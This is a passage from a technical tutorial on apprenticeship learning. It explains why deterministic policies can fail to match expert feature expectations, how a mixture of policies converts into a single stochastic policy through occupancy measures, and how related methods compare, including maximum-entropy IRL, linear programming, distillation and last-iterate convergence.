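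A deterministic policy can also match more vectors if it may depend on time. Suppose the agent can collect either the first feature or the second at each step from step 1 on. If it collects the first at steps 1 to 6 and at step 12, and the second at all other steps, the discounted totals at γ = 0.9 are 4.4995 and 4.5005. Time dependence doesn't help in the original example, where only the first action affects the totals.

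### Finding the best deterministic policy

Even when a good deterministic policy exists, finding it can be very hard. Suppose the start state again comes in several versions, this time three with probabilities 2/12, 3/12 and 7/12. A deterministic policy can then choose A with an overall probability of 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 or 12 twelfths. The closest it can get to one half is 5/12 or 7/12, which misses each feature total by 0.75.

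With many versions, deciding whether a deterministic policy can hit a given share exactly is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Delgrange and colleagues use essentially this construction to prove that finding a deterministic stationary policy with given expected totals is NP-complete even for two objectives. They note that the corresponding problem for randomised policies with memory can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives.

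Subset sum becomes easy if we allow a small error, but other cases remain hard. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* shows that one special case of finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour of a graph can visit every node exactly once and return to its start.

An example with a single feature shows why allowing a small error does not make a deterministic policy easier to find. Suppose there are 100 states, γ = 0.99, each action follows one edge of a graph, and the feature is 1 in the start state and 0 elsewhere. A deterministic policy that returns to the start every L steps has a discounted total of 1/(1−γᴸ). This is 1.577 for a full tour of all 100 states and 1.587 for a cycle of 99, and shorter cycles give larger totals. A policy that never returns has a total of 1. Any deterministic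 stationary policy within 0.009 of 1.577 is therefore a full tour, and finding one is as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle. A mixture can often reach 1.577 without a full tour by combining a policy that returns quickly with one that never returns.

For problems with a single constraint, such as a limit on expected cost, McMahan's algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the error. The policy may depend on the whole history, so this doesn't contradict the example with the tour. Feature matching has up to 2k constraints, because each feature total must be neither too high nor too low. McMahan says that even approximation is provably intractable with more than one constraint of the kinds he studies. But his formulation requires the policy to respect the budget exactly, and he cites efficient algorithms that achieve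 the optimal value by exceeding the budget. Feature matching can tolerate a small violation, so the negative result does not settle what is possible there with policies that depend on history.

Particular problems can still be solvable even when the worst case is hard. Delgrange and colleagues write the search for a deterministic stationary policy as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. On 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states, they approximated the best trade-offs that deterministic policies can achieve, even though there were often more than 10^10,000 such policies.

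## Replacing the mixture with a single stochastic policy

A deterministic policy that matches the expert may not exist, and can be very hard to find when it does. The problem is much easier if the policy can randomise at every step. For every mixture, there is a stationary stochastic policy with exactly the same feature expectations, and *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* gives a short formula for it.

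### The conversion

Suppose a mixture draws policies π₁, …, πₙ with probabilities λ₁, …, λₙ, and let xᵢ(s, a) be the occupancy measure of πᵢ, the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Because the agent draws once per episode, the mixture's occupancy measure is the average

x(s, a) = λ₁x₁(s, a) + … + λₙxₙ(s, a).

The converted policy chooses each action in proportion to this average:

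π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

In a state that the mixture never visits, this is 0/0, and any action will do, because the converted policy never gets there either.

We have to show that the converted policy's own occupancy measure is x. Every occupancy measure satisfies a balance condition, known as the Bellman flow constraints:

Σ_a x(s, a) = D(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s|s′, a′).

The discounted visits to s equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of moves into s. Each component of the mixture satisfies this condition. Since the condition is linear and the λᵢ sum to 1, the average x satisfies it too. Multiplying both sides by π(a|s) turns the left side into x(s, a):

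x(s, a) = π(a|s) · [ D(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s|s′, a′) ].

The occupancy measure of π satisfies this same equation, so it remains to show that the equation has only one solution. If it had two, their difference z would satisfy

z(s, a) = γ π(a|s) Σ_{s′,a′} z(s′, a′) P(s|s′, a′).

Taking absolute values and summing over all state-action pairs gives Σ|z| ≤ γ Σ|z|, because the probabilities in π and P sum to 1. Since γ < 1, z must be zero, so x is the occupancy measure of π. Summing the feature vectors weighted by x therefore gives µ(π), so µ(π) equals the mixture's feature expectations.

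The balance condition also holds for policies with memory, so even if the expert's choices depend on the whole history, some stationary stochastic policy has the same feature expectations. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, extend this result to infinite state and action spaces and to some problems without discounting. They write that they know of no formal proof even for finite problems, but adding one line to the 2008 proof covers the finite case.

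### Why averaging the action probabilities fails

Merging policies by averaging their action probabilities in each state generally gives the wrong feature expectations, because the average includes choices that a policy would make in states it never reaches.

For example, let policy 1 enter a state s and play c there, which leads to an absorbing state with features (1, 0). Policy 2 goes straight to an absorbing state with features (0, 1), but it would play d in s, which leads to an absorbing state with features (0, 0). With γ = 0.9, the two policies have the vectors (8.1, 0) and (0, 9), so an equal mixture has (4.05, 4.5). A policy with averaged action probabilities enters s half the time and plays d on half of those visits, which gives (2.025, 4.5). The conversion always plays c in s, because only policy 1 visits s, so it keeps (4.05, 4.5).

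When both policies visit a state, the conversion weights each policy's action probabilities by how often that policy visits the state. If two equally likely policies make 9 and 1 discounted visits to a state, their action probabilities there get weights of 90% and 10%. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses the same construction for episodes of fixed length and justifies it on the grounds that a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure but not in its action probabilities.

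In a problem small enough to store in tables, the conversion takes almost no extra computation. Solving one system of |S| linear equations gives a policy's occupancy measure, and multiplying that measure by the feature values gives all k feature expectations. This takes less computation than solving one system per feature, so a user of the projection algorithm could compute occupancy measures anyway and then use them to get the converted policy.

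### Finding the policy with one linear program

The flow constraints also make it possible to skip the rounds altogether. Any non-negative x that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, so a learner can search over x directly. Syed, Bowling and Schapire do this with a linear program, using the same worst-case objective and non-negative weights as in Syed and Schapire's game:

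maximise B over B and x ≥ 0, subject to the flow constraints and

B ≤ Σ_{s,a} φᵢ(s) x(s, a) − µ̂ᵢ for every feature i.

B is the apprentice's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. The same formula as before converts the solution x into a policy. In the three-action example, if p_A and p_B are the probabilities of choosing A and B, the constraints reduce to B ≤ 9p_A − 4.5 and B ≤ 9p_B − 4.5. The best solution is p_A = p_B = ½, which gives B = 0. If a negated copy of each feature is included, B reaches 0 only if the policy's feature expectations equal µ̂_E.

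They measured how long each method took to find a policy that earned at least 95% of the expert's value on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. Every method was given the expert's exact feature expectations. The times below are in seconds on a desktop computer, averaged over ten trials. The conversion column gives the total time to run multiplicative weights with a linear-programming planner in every round and then convert the mixture to a single policy.

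| Grid | Features | Multiplicative weights, policy iteration | Multiplicative weights with conversion | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

The paper's reported speed-up of up to two orders of magnitude is correct for the row with one feature per cell. With 64 features, the linear program was between 2.5 and 7 times faster than multiplicative weights with policy iteration. The conversion appears very slow in this table because of the time spent calling a linear-programming solver in every round. A user could instead keep policy iteration as the planner and solve one linear system per policy.

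The linear program did worse than multiplicative weights on a driving simulator with three experts, each optimal for one feature (speed, avoiding collisions or staying on the road) and mediocre for the other two. No policy can beat such an expert on its best feature, so the largest possible B is 0. Many policies reach it, and the solver may return any of them. Averaged over random reward weights, the linear program's policies earned 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12 with the three experts, while those from multiplicative weights earned 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74. Both methods beat the experts, who earned 8.25, 6.32 and 7.49.

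These averages are too high for weights that sum to 1, because the largest possible feature totals were 10, 5 and 5, which would cap the average at 6.67. The random weights probably didn't sum to 1, but this does not affect the ranking. A second linear program might close the gap by keeping B at its best value and maximising the sum of the feature totals, but the paper does not include this step.

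### What the conversion preserves and what it changes

The conversion preserves the expected discounted number of visits to every state-action pair. It therefore preserves the expected discounted total of any reward that depends only on the current state and action, including rewards that are not linear in the features. However, it can change what happens within individual episodes.

Take a task in which the agent chooses between features (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step, with γ = 0.9. Half the time, a mixture follows a policy that always picks the first, and otherwise one that always picks the second. Each episode then has totals of (10, 0) or (0, 10). The task has only one state, and both actions have an occupancy of 5, so the converted policy flips a fair coin at every step. Its mean totals are also (5, 5), but the variance of each total is only

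¼ · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(4(1−γ²)) = 1.32.

This is a standard deviation of 1.15, compared with 5 for the mixture.

Under any linear reward, the mixture and the coin-flipping policy both earn 5w₁ + 5w₂ on average. They can differ, however, on a limit that applies to each episode. If the first total measures exposure to a chemical and must never exceed 8, the mixture breaks the limit in half of all episodes, while the coin-flipping policy breaks it in fewer than 4%, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the totals instead measure progress on two jobs, and a job is useful only once its total reaches 8, the mixture gets a job to 8 in every episode, while the coin-flipping policy does so in fewer than 7%.

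The conversion can also make totals more variable. Suppose a toll road and a free road meet at a junction halfway through a trip. One policy takes the toll road before the junction and the free road after it, and the other does the reverse. An equal mixture of the two pays exactly one toll on every trip. The converted policy chooses independently on each half, because the state at the junction does not record how the car got there. It pays no toll on a quarter of trips and two tolls on another quarter, so a driver with money for only one toll could not complete the two-toll trips.

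The conversion doesn't always lead to erratic behaviour. For example, a car might start in the middle lane, with a mixture of one policy that moves to the left lane and stays there and another that moves to the right lane and stays there. Only one policy ever visits each outer lane, so the converted policy makes a random choice at the start and then stays in whichever lane it moves to. The converted policy and the mixture differ only when the component policies pass through the same state and act differently there.

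The converted policy also depends on γ. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then ends the episode. With nine repetitions, every episode has ten steps. At γ = 0.9, the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure stops with probability 5.9% at each step, so its episodes last 16.8 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, they last about 10.5. A policy can therefore match the discounted totals without matching the actual episode lengths, which could matter if the user chose γ for convenience.

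Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises one expected total while keeping others above given thresholds, often object to mixtures. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture meets the thresholds only on average over the random draw of a policy, so the policy drawn may violate them badly. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) describes a mixture that is sometimes to the left of a safe region and sometimes to the right, and looks acceptable only because the violations cancel. Converting that mixture to a single policy would not help, because the conversion preserves the time spent in every state, including the unsafe ones.

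### Many mixtures match the same features

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise a different objection, that many mixtures can have the same feature expectations and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing among them. If the three-action example had a fourth action D with features (½, ½), then D alone would match the expert, as would an equal mixture of A and B, or any combination of that mixture with D. The occupancy-measure conversion does not resolve the ambiguity, since it turns each of these mixtures into a different policy.

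Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over whole paths that has the largest entropy among all those that match the expert's features. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference among paths beyond what the features require. When actions have definite outcomes, the result has the form

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) is the path's vector of feature totals, θ has one weight per feature, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and higher rewards make a path exponentially more likely. To find θ, the method maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's expected ones, so at the maximum the two match.

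In the task with a repeated choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights make all paths equally likely. The maximum-entropy solution for an expert at (5, 5) is therefore a coin flip at every step rather than the mixture of two constant policies. In the four-action example, the maximum-entropy solution gives A, B and D a probability of one third each and never chooses C. But no finite θ gives C a probability of exactly zero, so the fitted weights would grow without limit. This can happen whenever µ_E is on the boundary of the achievable set, as it usually is for an optimal expert. Ziebart and colleagues use a fitting method that acts like a penalty on large weights, which limits their size but makes the match slightly inexact.

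The maximum-entropy model maximizes entropy over whole paths, not separate decisions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. The model takes that road two thirds of the time, because it gives each route equal probability. A model that chooses at random between equally good actions at each junction takes it half the time.

When outcomes are random, the true maximum-entropy distribution is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues approximate it by assuming that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour. Their approximation favours gambles. An action that leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability is valued at ln(½e¹⁰ + ½) = 9.3, although its expected reward is 5. The model would make it about 74 times as likely as an action with a certain reward of 5. Ziebart and others later addressed this with causal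 entropy, which takes into account that the agent cannot know future outcomes when it acts.

If the true reward is linear in the features, every matching mixture has value w*·µ_E, so the choice among them does not affect the apprentice's value. Maximum entropy therefore does not improve on Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. A user may even prefer D, which is deterministic, to a policy that picks A, B or D at random.

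The choice between a mixture and a single stochastic policy does matter for predicting what the expert will do. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments described by 22 features. A deterministic policy takes one route from a given origin to a given destination. A mixture of 23 policies, which is enough to match 22 features, therefore gives positive probability to at most 23 routes. The maximum-entropy model gives positive probability to every route it considers.

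The data came from 25 drivers over 12 weeks. On 7,403 held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the actual route on average. The best alternative, based on separate choices at each junction, covered 77.7%, and choosing the fastest route covered 72.4%. These differences are statistically significant. However, none of the alternatives was a feature-matching mixture, so the experiment does not test the objection directly.

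### Policies stored in neural networks

The conversion needs the occupancy of every state-action pair, which is practical for a grid of 16,384 cells but not for a policy that reads camera images. Storing the whole mixture is also inconvenient, since thirty networks, each with a billion 16-bit parameters, take up 60 gigabytes. Averaging their parameters is ineffective for deep networks, according to Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) in *ReLOAD*.

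One alternative is to distil the mixture, which means training a new network to imitate it. The user runs the mixture in a simulator, draws a policy for each episode, and records the states and actions with weight γᵗ at step t. Training a network to predict the recorded actions by maximum likelihood minimises

−Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) log π(a|s),

and the minimum is at π(a|s) = x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b). So a network with enough capacity and data would learn the converted policy without anyone computing an occupancy measure.

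Game-playing programs use the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes neural fictitious self-play, in which a network learns the average of a player's past strategies from stored states and actions. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) trains its average-strategy network from a buffer holding a random sample of all the data recorded so far, so the program need not store the old networks.

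Distillation is behavioural cloning of the mixture, so small errors can still build up over an episode. But the learner can simulate as many demonstrations as computing time allows, and it can check the new policy's feature expectations against the expert's. At γ = 0.9, 393 simulated episodes are enough to estimate 64 feature totals to within 1 each, a tenth of the largest possible total, with probability 95%.

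### Training one policy from the start

Many methods never build a mixture. Ho and colleagues, for example, update a single stochastic policy in small steps. Unlike the linear program, their method doesn't need a variable for each state and action, and they used it with observations of more than 600 continuous features. But its guarantee is weaker. They prove convergence only to a local minimum, because the problem is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the parameters of a network.

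*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) also updates one policy to bring its feature expectations closer to the expert's. It learns the features along with the policy and doesn't train a separate reward function. Learning the features avoids choosing them by hand, but the matching guarantee then holds only if the true reward is linear in the learned features.

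Another common shortcut is to run the rounds as usual and keep one of the policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives pseudocode that returns the policy with the lowest validation error. With an exact planner, keeping one policy fails in the three-action example, because no deterministic policy comes close to the expert. However, the pseudocode's planner adds an entropy bonus, so every round produces a stochastic policy.

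In the three-action example, such a planner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ is the size of the bonus. With w = (0.51, 0.49), an ordinary planner returns A. With τ = 1, the entropy-regularised planner chooses A with probability 54.2%, B with 45.3% and C with 0.5%, which gives a vector of (4.88, 4.07). If the weights change slightly to (0.49, 0.51), an ordinary planner switches to B, while the regularised policy only swaps the probabilities of A and B.

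### Making the last policy converge

Without such a bonus, the policies may never converge, even though their average does. Moskovitz and colleagues give an example from constrained reinforcement learning in which a simulated walker has to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. During training, the walker switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, but the learning curves looked stable when averaged over several training runs.

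A simple game shows the cause. One player chooses a number u to make the product uv small, and the other chooses v to make it large. The solution is (0, 0). If the players start at distance 1 from the solution and both take gradient steps of size 0.1, they circle it and drift outwards, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 away. Moskovitz and colleagues use optimistic updates, which replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This bends the path inwards, to a distance of about 0.006 after 1,000 steps. Both players have to use these updates, because Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some games making only one player optimistic is not enough. A user therefore can't change only how the reward weights are updated and leave the policy's learning rule alone.

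Their convergence theorem applies to problems that are convex in the occupancy measure, and their evidence for neural networks is experimental. Speed can also be a problem. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) discusses an earlier result about optimistic multiplicative weights, which would be a natural modification of Syed and Schapire's algorithm. The last strategy this method produces converges, but no single rate holds for all games, so convergence can be extremely slow in some.

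*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) avoids this by having each player use the running average of its strategies in every round. If payoffs are linear, the player can calculate what its latest strategy alone would have earned by subtracting t − 1 times the previous round's payoff from t times the payoff in round t. The underlying learning algorithm then proceeds as if it had used that strategy. In apprenticeship learning, payoffs are linear in the occupancy measure, so using the running average means converting the mixture to a single policy in every round. This is easy with tables but brings back the original difficulty with neural networks.

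Lu and colleagues add an entropy bonus so that the last policy converges. The bonus gives each set of weights a unique best policy that changes smoothly with the weights. If their method solves each regularised planning problem accurately, it needs on the order of 1/ε² policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. A simpler version starts from an accurate solution, makes only one policy update each time the weights change, and needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 evaluations. The previous rate they list for several constraints was 1/ε¹⁰, which applies to episodes of fixed length and does not require that every state can be a start state.

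These results are about constrained problems, not imitation. Feature matching can be written as a constrained problem with two constraints per feature, but analyses of this kind usually assume that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack. In feature matching, the only slack is the error the user allows.

Recent theory on imitation learning often still gives guarantees only for an average over policies. The loss bound in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, applies to the average value of the policies from all rounds. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise both extreme policies and extreme rewards, and prove that the regularised gap between apprentice and expert shrinks as 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations.

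This is consistent with the coin-flip argument, by which reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, because with a quadratic penalty the gap measures the squared difference in feature expectations. If the feature expectations of apprentice and expert differ by a vector Δ, the largest value of w·Δ − (β/2)‖w‖² over all w is ‖Δ‖²/(2β). A regularised gap of order 1/N therefore still allows a difference in feature expectations, and so in value, of order 1/√N.
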